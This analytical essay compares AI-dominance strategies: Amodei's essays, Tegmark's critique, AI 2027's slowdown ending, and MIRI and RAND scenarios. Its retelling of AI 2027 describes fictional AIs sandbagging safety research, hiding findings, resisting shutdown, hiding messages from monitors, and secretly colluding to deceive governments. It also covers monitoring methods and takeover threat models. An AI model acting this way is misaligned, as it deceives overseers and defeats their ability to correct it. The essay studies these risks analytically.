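The biggest change in the 2026 essay is its concern about the democracies themselves. Amodei describes several ways to seize power with AI: armies of autonomous drones, software that reads a whole country's communications, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

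Amodei mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to run a drone army alone. Aschenbrenner has a similar fear about robot soldiers. The law may offer little protection, since Amodei writes that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties.

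Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, through new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He recommends great caution with autonomous weapons, and oversight that doesn't come only from the executive branch. He also suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products to manipulate opinion.

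*The Adolescence of Technology* is consistent with Amodei's earlier statements on China and chips, but it makes a durable advantage look much less attractive than they did. A few people could turn the drone army that protects the coalition from autocracies against the coalition's own citizens, and if the coalition has no military equal, nobody outside could stop them. An "eternal 1991" needs the leading democracies to stay democratic for as long as it lasts, and Amodei says that some of their safeguards are already eroding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, nevertheless found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

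The limits he proposes also depend on other companies besides Anthropic. The Decoder reported that critics of the essay pointed to Anthropic's own $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants. If Amodei is right about the constitution, the Pentagon could analyse recordings of public conversations under the "any lawful purpose" terms that Anthropic's competitors have accepted.

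### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's scenario *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible worlds, which differ in whether Washington has tightened its controls on chips. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Chinese models don't match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The world economy depends on American AI, Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies, and the American advantage deters attack. In the worse world, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers have broken into more of the world's critical infrastructure.

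Anthropic expects the lead to sustain itself through chips and diplomacy. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chipmaker, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI that does its own research will speed up this process. Better AI also makes the United States a more attractive partner, and each new partner adds to the market for American AI and to the coalition that sets the rules.

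This is a much milder victory than the one Amodei described in 2024. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. China keeps its government and its AI and makes no final bargain to stop competing, while the United States gains leverage over it on trade and AI governance. The result resembles hegemony more than unipolarity, since much of it depends on other countries choosing American technology. The effect on security is harder to judge, because a China two years behind in 2030 will have the AI that the United States had in 2028, and nobody knows whether that would deter a country with the AI of 2030.

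The lead of 12 to 24 months is also a goal. Anthropic put the actual lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", and blamed smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and the copying of American models for keeping the lead so short. The company has a commercial interest in the remedies, which would weaken its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad, though they could still be good policy. According to The Decoder, Amodei used a policy essay in June to call for a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries, which is almost the same as the first step of the entente.

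### Tegmark's suicide race

Within days of the entente proposal's publication, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, attacked it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that the strategy fails even for someone who cares only about American power, because China will race if the West does, and both will neglect safety. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because it ends in disaster for both sides if either finishes.

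The argument depends on his claim that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wrote in 2024 that most alignment work taught models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and compared the result to a committed Nazi who has learned to hide his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other systems, and said research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He saw no sense in a company keeping its plan secret, since even if it lost the race, it would want its competitors' AI to be under control.

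Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", his term for controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Countries would allow any tool AI that met national safety standards. They would forbid AGI until its developers could give numerical guarantees like those regulators already demand elsewhere, such as the requirement that the risk of a nuclear meltdown be below 0.0001 per cent a year. He expects China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as it has for medicines and aircraft, and then to join the United States in pressing all other countries to adopt them.

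For Tegmark to be right, China's leaders must fear uncontrolled AI enough to ban their own companies from building it, but not enough to stay out of a suicidal race if the Americans start one. Both could be true of a government that fears American domination more than it fears AI. But then an American promise to hold back would have to be very convincing, and Tegmark's national standards don't include a way for either country to check that the other is following its own.

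A commenter on the post saw a deeper disagreement over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and suspected that he would put lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it. These are someone else's guesses about Amodei, but they explain how he could take Tegmark's warning about losing control seriously and still want to race. The case for the entente depends on how much it changes each risk. If it raised the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of lasting authoritarianism by 40, it would be worth doing unless losing control were more than four times as bad as lasting authoritarianism. Tegmark would put the increase in the chance of losing control far higher than 10 points, which would weaken the case for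 the entente.

### Spending the lead

The best answer to Tegmark is that he treats two separate parts of the entente, scaling quickly and keeping chips from China, as one. Only fast scaling brings uncontrollable AI closer. Keeping chips from China holds back the competitor that would make it dangerous to slow down. The leader can then use part of its lead for safety work, as in Aschenbrenner's plan, without inspectors or trust in Beijing. Amodei makes roughly this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes the lead as a buffer of a few years that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. He also denies that disaster is the likely result of building it. He argues that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training data, so one should not assume that they will pursue a single goal by any means available.

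A lead over China helps only if someone uses the extra time, and American companies are also racing each other. Amodei wants a common legal framework to restrain them, but he admits that American policymakers have rejected even most of the simplest measures because there is so much money to be made. In January 2026 he still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

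By September he had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, though he expects progress to still seem fast. This moved him some way towards Tegmark's position, but he had not softened on China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also uses the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. This is the most defensible version of the entente, because it keeps the chip controls and gives up much of the hurry.

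Amodei's strategy still needs to account for what China does in the meantime. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), points out that Amodei wants China's help in slowing AI down while describing the country as a "grave danger". China's commerce ministry has already responded with hostility. Amodei estimates that the chip controls give the democracies only a few years. If nobody has learned to control powerful AI by then, the democracies will need an agreement with China, which they will have spent those years trying to hold back.

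## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps using an AI that is secretly working against it, and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using that AI, rebuilds its AI so that people can trust it, and still beats China. By 2030, the United States controls a world government.

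Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the leader to use some of its lead for safety. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain, the fictional American company, uses up its whole lead this way and has to regain it. It wins through an agreement with China, but two AIs negotiate the terms and the Chinese government never learns what they really are.

### A vote of six to four

By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 do most of OpenBrain's research. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it does not have the goals OpenBrain tried to give it. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Its reasoning is also hard to read because it consists of long strings of numbers. A model that reasons in text carries forward about 17 bits of information with each word or word fragment, while the strings of numbers could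 carry more than 1,000 times as much.

Two findings raise suspicions about Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to it, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover that its tasks give it no reason to have. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. After the outcry, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, in which company leaders and government officials jointly manage the company. Some researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

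OpenBrain then locks the memory bank through which copies of Agent-4 shared their thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. Several dozen outside experts join the safety team and question frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about its past research. The copies contradict each other. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

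The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in written English. OpenBrain doesn't train it to make this reasoning look good, since that would teach it to hide things, and other software rewords the reasoning so that Safer-1 can't slip coded messages into it. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Its goals are still wrong, but it can't plot without someone noticing. Researchers use it to test many training methods, reading each new model's reasoning to see whether it has the intended goals.

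By January 2028, Safer-2 is ready. It is aligned, and people can read its reasoning. Safer-2 supervises the building of Safer-3, which is smarter, but people can no longer read its reasoning. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent in April. The people checking Safer-4 rely on tests and safety arguments that AIs mostly wrote.

### The merger

OpenBrain's pause lets DeepCent catch up by December 2027. The President compensates by giving OpenBrain more computing power. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, he shuts down the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while China has 10 per cent. The United States as a whole has about 70 per cent, but a good part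 of it sits in small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure. The other companies' leaders could delay these measures in court, but they accept token payments because they get places in the new organisation.

After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Its power comes from the Spec, the document that specifies the AIs' goals and whose orders they follow. Some members start to fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly write its own authority into the Spec, and the AIs would then build successors with the same hidden loyalty. *AI 2027* gives these members believable excuses. An executive can tell himself that he must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal, and the President can tell himself that nobody voted for the executive.

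The committee adopts rules against this. Any change to the Spec needs the approval of the full committee, whose formal decisions outrank any one leader's orders. The AIs are not allowed to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Members can also read each other's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly get superhuman help with a plot. Reading the models' thoughts helps too, because it would expose a secret loyalty as easily as a secret goal.

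### "We win, they lose"

China sees the gap in computing power, wants both countries to slow down, and considers going to war if they don't. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement. Each country would register its advanced chips with the other, and inspectors would supervise the installation of tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. Each side would assume the other had some hidden data centres, but these wouldn't matter much at first. A country that kept 5 per cent of its computing power secret could do research at only about 5 per cent of its former speed. The governments still agree on nothing, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither believes the devices would catch a cheat.

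By February 2028, the United States is ahead again, but not far enough to dictate terms. Safer-3 has a research progress multiplier of 200, and DeepCent's model has one of 150. At those rates, the Americans make almost 17 years of ordinary algorithmic progress in a month, and the Chinese make 12.5. American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40 per cent, but the ratio between the two multipliers is smaller than in August 2027, when they were 25 and 10.

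The President asks Safer-3 for advice, and it describes three strategies. The United States could hold its AIs back and let China overtake it. It could race until it was strong enough to crush China militarily or destroy it from within, at the risk of a war that might go nuclear. Or it could make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted, with more time to handle the technology safely. The President chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". Ronald Reagan described his Cold War strategy this way, and the investor Marc Andreessen has proposed it for AI. The President reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two countries can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

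Both countries then rush to build robots. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts converting car factories and expects to produce a million robots and other machines a month by midyear. Many are weapons, but by May the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

China has meanwhile made OpenBrain's original mistake. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same problem as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that seems good to everyone involved. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick, but they agree to run American-designed tests on their own computers, and the model passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security on those computers, and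 the talks make no progress.

### The deal of July 2028

DeepCent-2 initiates contact with Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge, in a way it could later deny, perhaps through coded phrases in public documents. It admits that it doesn't care about China at all. It wants to accumulate power and computing resources and do research forever, spreading through space to get what it needs. The Chinese people are in its way, and it would betray them for little in return.

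Safer-4 answers that it really is loyal to the Americans and expects one day to help them and their allies settle the universe. The two AIs then make a deal. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so Safer-4 can mostly do as it likes there. If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will allow it in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources in space.

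*AI 2027* explains in a note that the split resembles a game-theoretic calculation more than a traditional negotiation, but it doesn't give the calculation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose DeepCent-2 had a one-in-five chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything the two sides were fighting over. Fighting would then be worth 18 per cent of the total to DeepCent-2 and 72 per cent to Safer-4, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave DeepCent-2 between 18 and 28 per cent. DeepCent-2 gives up China for little in return because, unlike Safer-4's side, it doesn't value China.

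Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, called Consensus-1. Its overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, and no later order or retraining can change that. They also design chips that can run only this AI. The two countries will replace their old chips in stages and at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. The countries don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own AIs.

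The governments need a reason to install the chips and allow the inspections, so the AIs also write a decoy treaty for publication. This peace agreement appears to give each country nearly everything it wants. The chips and inspections are real, but they enforce a different treaty from the one China's leaders think they have signed.

Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, so the President knows that China's AI has betrayed China and that regime change in Beijing is on offer. The rest of the Oversight Committee can presumably find out from the model's logs. China's leaders have only DeepCent-2's false account, and the public in both countries has only the decoy. AI 2027 doesn't mention any attempt by the White House to warn Beijing. In theory, the White House could do so and take a lie detector test to prove its honesty, but China wouldn't trust an American lie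 detector, and China's own AIs could rig a Chinese one.

The President rejected a compromise with China in February, and the treaty he accepts in July only looks like one. The Vice President, who is running to succeed him, was trailing badly in March but is five points ahead by September, partly because of the treaty. The committee has worked hard to give both parties equal access to AI, but voters are rewarding the government for a treaty whose real terms they don't know.

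The deal also binds the Americans. If Consensus-1 ignores all later orders, no future president or Congress can take back DeepCent-2's share of space or correct a mistake in the terms. In the race ending, Consensus-1 serves two misaligned AIs. *AI 2027* calls those AIs and others like them "Conditioners", C. S. Lewis's term for people who could mould all later generations as they pleased. In the slowdown ending, the Conditioners are the Oversight Committee.

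### 2029 and 2030

In the scenario, the Vice President wins the election easily. Robots soon become common, and people gain fusion power and cures for many diseases. Economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold over a few years, so an economy that used to double every 20 years would double in seven or eight months. Many people lose their jobs and live on a generous basic income. Basic income and foreign aid also end poverty in developing countries. Everyone has enough, but inequality grows enormously, and even trillionaires rank below the few people who control the AIs.

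The government mostly lets people find their own way through these changes. They have superintelligent advisers on their phones, which try to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government also has a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly limits to fighting real crime. The AI is so good at public relations that much of the possible dissent never develops.

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. The protests lead to a bloodless, drone-assisted coup and then to democratic elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences have been planning this for years. Similar things happen in other countries, and international conflicts die down or end in America's favour. Countries then join a federal world government, called the United Nations but obviously controlled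 by America. People begin to settle the solar system.

This goes much further than Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China alone. It is closer to Amodei's later idea of weakening autocracies from the inside, except that here the autocracy has already signed a peace treaty. Nobody dies in the coup, but it is arguably still an act of war, because a foreign government's AI plans and equips it.

It is hard to tell how far other countries consent to the new order. They join the world government only after superintelligences have removed some of their leaders, and their citizens may be getting political advice from the same systems. In Bostrom's terms, the order is close to a singleton, since the AIs that enforce it could stop any challenger from growing. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls the ending utopia "from the US perspective" in a response that Kokotajlo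 republished with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

Much of Buterin's response is about technologies people could use to defend themselves against a hostile AI. These would also help a country stay out of an American-led order, but only if it could get them from an independent source. After the treaty, the most capable AIs in both the United States and China enforce the same secret terms. A country that wanted to resist would have to rely for its defences on either much weaker AIs or the systems it was resisting.

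### What becomes of the Oversight Committee

The committee could decide the 2028 election, since Safer-3 would be the best campaign adviser in the world. But the members support different candidates and can read each other's logs, so they agree to give both major parties the same access. Some agree out of idealism, and others because a colleague might otherwise go to the press. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats without giving details. His opponent wants Congress to take over, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

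According to *AI 2027*, this combination of normal elections and a committee with all the hard power "can't last indefinitely". Intelligence will be so cheap that ordinary people can use AI to find out who runs their country. Once they understand how powerful the committee is, they will demand that it hand control to democratic institutions. The committee will then have to either give up its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy.

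The committee might give up power because its members disagree. If some of them plotted against democracy, others could alert the press or Congress. Congress would be helpless against a united committee whose AIs ran the government, the economy and the army, but a divided committee couldn't turn all the AIs against Congress. Undecided members might not want to defend a power grab in public. Control could then pass to Congress, where more people would care about the interests of outsiders, and eventually back to the public.

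The Oversight Committee might keep its power. Some members would have no moral objection, and others might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they lost power. They would also have the easiest route to dictatorship in history. The AI could tell them which plans were almost certain to work, and could steer public opinion to make the takeover non-violent or even superficially democratic. They could purge colleagues who objected, or buy them off. Once in control, they could probably remain so indefinitely.

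Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible and give no odds, but they think the struggle would be over early. Safer-4 would have foreseen this in 2028, so by 2030 every member of the committee probably knows whether they have a stable grip on power, even if nobody outside the committee can tell.

*AI 2027* states in a footnote that if the committee permanently denied people honest AI to hide its own power, that would count as subverting democracy. This makes the happier outcome look less likely, because the public model released in May 2028 has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI, and the advisers of 2029 are not honest about everything. If the committee's power is one of the subjects they avoid, the committee has already begun to do what the footnote describes.

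People outside the United States have a further problem, because Americans rule the world whether the committee of up to 20 people keeps its power or gives it up to Congress. In early 2028, the committee's members discuss whether the Spec should give equal weight to everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but they mostly avoid deciding.

### What had to go right

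The harshest criticism of this ending comes from Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who speaks for himself and not the institute. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he praises the scenario as a whole but thinks only the race ending is realistic. He says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and calls it an exercise in hope, which he doesn't object to as long as readers know that is what they are reading.

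Several of the miracles concern Agent-4. Harms expects that an AI this capable would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres in advance or arrange for something bad to happen if anyone switched it off. A reasonable reply is that an AI caught escaping would face a much harsher crackdown than one caught lying about its research, and that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics. But Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, took the possibility seriously enough to write another story about it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two features of the original: the easy shutdown of Agent-4 and OpenBrain's dominance among American companies.

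OpenBrain also solves alignment in about three months by training many models, reading their reasoning, and discarding the ones with the wrong goals. Harms objects that selecting hard for models that seem safe can also select for models that hide their reasoning well. The danger is smaller than if OpenBrain directly trained a model to have innocent-looking reasoning, but it grows with every round of selection. After Safer-2, people can no longer read the most advanced model's reasoning, so any mistake the researchers missed could carry over from one model to the next. The alignment solution is the weakest part of the story, and if it fails, the slowdown ending becomes the race ending delayed by a few months.

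The slowdown ending also depends on politicians acting sensibly. Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders who are used to managing people tend to think that better oversight will fix the problem. One participant in the forum discussion of *AGI probably not 2027*, another critique of the scenario, similarly finds the White House's foresight implausible. *AI 2027* partly answers these objections by depicting the slowdown as a close call that passes by a 6–4 vote and requires a leak and a public outcry.

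OpenBrain can stop without losing its lead because the other American companies are three to nine months behind. In the AI Futures Project's later story, two strong competitors are only one month behind, which looked more realistic by early 2026. Companies that close could overtake OpenBrain during the October pause, and their leaders would have less reason to accept token payments and a seat on someone else's committee. MIRI's Harms expects any country that stops to be overtaken. He adds that if both countries stopped, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and continue there, while the two governments secretly continued their own research.

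The American victory also depends on China failing to align its AI. DeepCent-2 betrays its government because it is misaligned, and it accepts little in return because it happens not to want Earth's resources. An AI that wanted them would have demanded more. If China had solved alignment too, Safer-4 would have had to negotiate with an AI loyal to Beijing. They would probably have agreed on something like the decoy treaty, leaving two superpowers at peace in 2030. The ending therefore requires the United States to solve a very hard problem in a few months while China, which has many experts of its own, fails at it and ends up with an AI that will betray it for little in return.

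Nobody uses nuclear weapons, although the President takes a great risk in February that someone will. China is already making vague threats, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how the two countries get through the spring without a war. From July, the danger falls because China's leaders believe they have a good treaty. By 2030 they know they don't, but AI is already part of their military, and DeepCent-2 could presumably block an order to launch. Russia's restraint is harder to explain. It has a large nuclear arsenal, lags far behind in AI, and hints at "strategic countermeasures" in early 2028. Unlike China, it has no superintelligence that could betray it. By 2030 the Americans may be able to disarm Russia by force or take over its systems, but AI 2027 says only that conflicts die down.

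Last, the members of the committee have to keep each other in check. Their rules are sensible, and members have partly selfish reasons to obey them, which makes their obedience more believable. Plotters fear that their allies will lose their nerve or that the AIs will turn on them. But the President commands the armed forces and the executives control the computers, so a shared log is only useful if someone can act on what it shows. Harms thinks that the fair election "smells like hopium". He expects Trump to try for a third term, which would either end the cooperation or lead him to use the AIs to get re-elected. He also can't see what keeps politics stable while people are angry about oligarchy, foreign rivals and the ownership of AIs that some regard as slaves.

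### A hopeful story that its authors do not recommend

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that they don't endorse many of the actions in either ending, though they think slowing down was better than racing. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. Their answer was a combination of luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They say it is not a plan anyone should aim for. Axios reported that the slowdown they have since recommended would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power over more companies and countries.

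Harms therefore disagrees with Kokotajlo and colleagues less than his phrase suggests. They all think the story is unlikely, and Harms thinks it even less likely than the others do. But an unlikely branch can still be a good forecast of what would happen if humans kept control, and that forecast deserves separate criticism. Even if OpenBrain aligns its AI, the American world government follows only if China's AI betrays China. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have assumed that China aligned its AI too, which would have led to a very different 2030.

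Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. They published it because they believe many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like it, and they ask the companies to sketch their own version in ten pages. In a footnote, they add that their conversations with employees suggest most people at the leading companies don't expect to slow down at all. Those people seem to hope for something more like the race ending, but with AIs that turn out to be aligned from the start.

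## Scenario sets in which US dominance is one outcome among several

*AI 2027* follows a single chain of events to each of its endings, so it shows how an American world order might come about but not how easily events could have gone another way. Several institutes and analysts have instead written sets of scenarios in which an American victory is one of several possible outcomes. These sets are most useful when two scenarios start from the same American lead and end very differently, because comparing them helps show what the outcome depends on.

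### Seven ways for a national project to fail

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, based their US National Project scenario on the plans of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. The government begins by helping companies with security and restricting exports. It then takes more and more control of AI development, perhaps by merging companies or backing one of them, and uses AI to automate AI research. If the resulting superintelligence obeys, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, shuts down competing projects and possibly forces other countries into a US-led international regime.

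The report has three other scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them, perhaps for decades. Light-Touch resembles the situation in 2025, with private companies in charge and little government interference. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that gets too far. Barnett and Scher rate four dangers in each scenario:

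| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Bad lock-in means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. Only the national project gets a high rating for this risk. Compared with Light-Touch, a national project keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists but puts more power in one place. The gap between Light-Touch's "mid" rating and the national project's "high" may be smaller than the table suggests, because Barnett and Scher say it is unclear whether Light-Touch would spread power more evenly. Light-Touch could also lead to American dominance if the government used a lead built by private companies to make other countries join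 its agreements.

Barnett and Scher list seven ways the national project could fail. China could overtake the United States. Terrorists or rogue states could get hold of dangerous AI. The project could provoke a war. Progress could stall because the country runs short of computing power or because automated research brings diminishing returns. The AI could be misaligned. Superintelligence might not produce a decisive advantage, for example if it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation. Finally, politics could fail because someone uses AI to seize power, or because people fear this so much that they don't use the superintelligence.

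Any one of these seven failures would defeat the project. If it had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one, and the failures were independent, it would succeed 48 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance, that falls to 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the failures aren't independent. For example, a longer lead would leave more time for alignment, but it might also give a rival more reason to attack.

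### What the project is supposed to achieve

Barnett and Scher think the national project is too dangerous to attempt, but they say that if the government goes ahead, one ultimate goal should be to stabilise the global order and allow "careful reflection on humanity's future". This goal differs from keeping America dominant. The United States would use its power to prevent catastrophes and to stop anyone, itself included, from making a bad order permanent, so that people had time to decide what to do next.

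They find earlier descriptions of such plans vague, and list questions a detailed plan would have to answer. What would the new global order look like? How could it avoid dictatorship? How would the world reach a point where the annual risk of extinction is insignificant? (Even a 1 per cent annual risk compounds to 63 per cent over a century.) And how little could the victor interfere in other countries while still keeping the world stable? That minimum might include surveillance by AI.

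Barnett and Scher don't answer these questions either. They consider most of them too vague to be research projects yet, and they note that a successful project could leave decisions about interference to its superintelligence. The countries affected would then have no say in those decisions.

They also ask what a decisive strategic advantage would consist of. It might require destroying other countries' nuclear weapons and AI, or it might be enough to demonstrate strength and credibly promise to share the benefits. They suggest that aiming for one particular capability could be much safer than building superintelligence and then looking for a use for it. For instance, AIs that could replace human workers might give the United States a large economic advantage without any further advance in AI. But turning that advantage into control over other countries takes time, which a rival could use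 to build similar AIs.

Barnett and Scher's more basic objection is that they expect advanced AIs, unlike earlier weapons such as the atomic bomb, to have goals of their own, perhaps including who should govern after a war. If they are right, a more capable AI would make its owner less secure, so using AI to gain power over other countries may be what they call "a fundamentally flawed strategy".

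This objection depends on alignment remaining unsolved, and Barnett and Scher mostly cite other work for that claim. They add that noticing and solving problems takes time, so a racing country will solve only the easiest ones. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could reject their high rating for loss of control. The high ratings for war and lock-in would be harder to dismiss, because even a perfectly obedient AI could frighten China or serve a dictator.

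Barnett and Scher want the leaders of a national project to recognize the danger and turn the project into an effort to halt AI development worldwide. Much of its earlier work would still be useful for a halt, such as protecting models from theft and finding out what other countries can do, and one project is easier to stop than several competing companies. But the leaders might have to give up the power they had been working to get.

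### Two American victories and a war

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), builds eight scenarios from two variables. The first is whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several do. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. In two of the eight scenarios, the United States gains power compared with its position before AGI.

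In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government. AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of its development. Other countries build comparable AI more than a year later and are years behind in using it. The US government decides who gets access and how to distribute the benefits.

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and China all build AGI. The technology favours neither attack nor defence, so the military balance doesn't suddenly collapse, and the United States can let AI spread among its allies. It gains its advantage by adopting AI faster than its adversaries and by working with allies to deny those adversaries chips.

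Whether AI favours attack helps decide what kind of American lead develops. If it does, letting many people use AI looks dangerous and the government has a reason to take over. The scenarios also differ in how much the United States needs allies. In the New '90s, it can lead in AI with far less help from other countries, whereas the coalition depends on allies that control parts of the chip supply chain. Both scenarios assume that alignment succeeds and that China stays behind. Pavel and colleagues admit that even a clear technical lead might bring no geopolitical advantage, since a country that copies quickly could get most of the benefits.

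Their grid can't explain why AGI strengthens one country and not another, because that result is one of its two variables. It is more informative to compare two of their scenarios that begin with a growing American lead, The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it is about to fall behind for good and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japanese leaders preferred war to economic strangulation and decline. In The New '90s, America's adversaries are too weak to challenge it. Pavel and colleagues don't explain how the United States gets through the months or years in which China can foresee American dominance and is still strong enough to resist it.

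The AGI Coup also begins as an American victory might, with a few well-funded companies racing ahead. But their AIs are misaligned, cooperate with one another and become too essential to switch off, and the United States loses power along with everyone else.

In an earlier draft of the scenarios, Pavel and colleagues classed dominance by one country or alliance as a failure of governance. They showed 26 experts this scenario, called "The SuperAGIPower", in which other countries are "left out in the AGI cold". The final report splits it into The New '90s, where the United States leads, and Authoritarian Advantage, where China does. Most countries would be left out in either case, and the final labels reflect the report's aim of helping American policymakers. The experts generally disliked describing the outcome as the United States winning or losing.

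### What a lead is worth

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, concentrates on how long an American lead could last. Its authors are Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who has built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and limited? Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough? And is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it planning to copy American advances and sell them cheaply? Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds, in which an American lead means very different things:

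| AI progress | Catching up | China | What an American lead means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | A narrow window in which to decide whether to stop others |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A "unipolar AI moment" and a chance to shape the world order |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | A short head start, useful mainly for building defences |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief time without rivals, in which to block them or prepare for them |
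| Bounded | Hard | Racing | An edge in a long, grinding competition |
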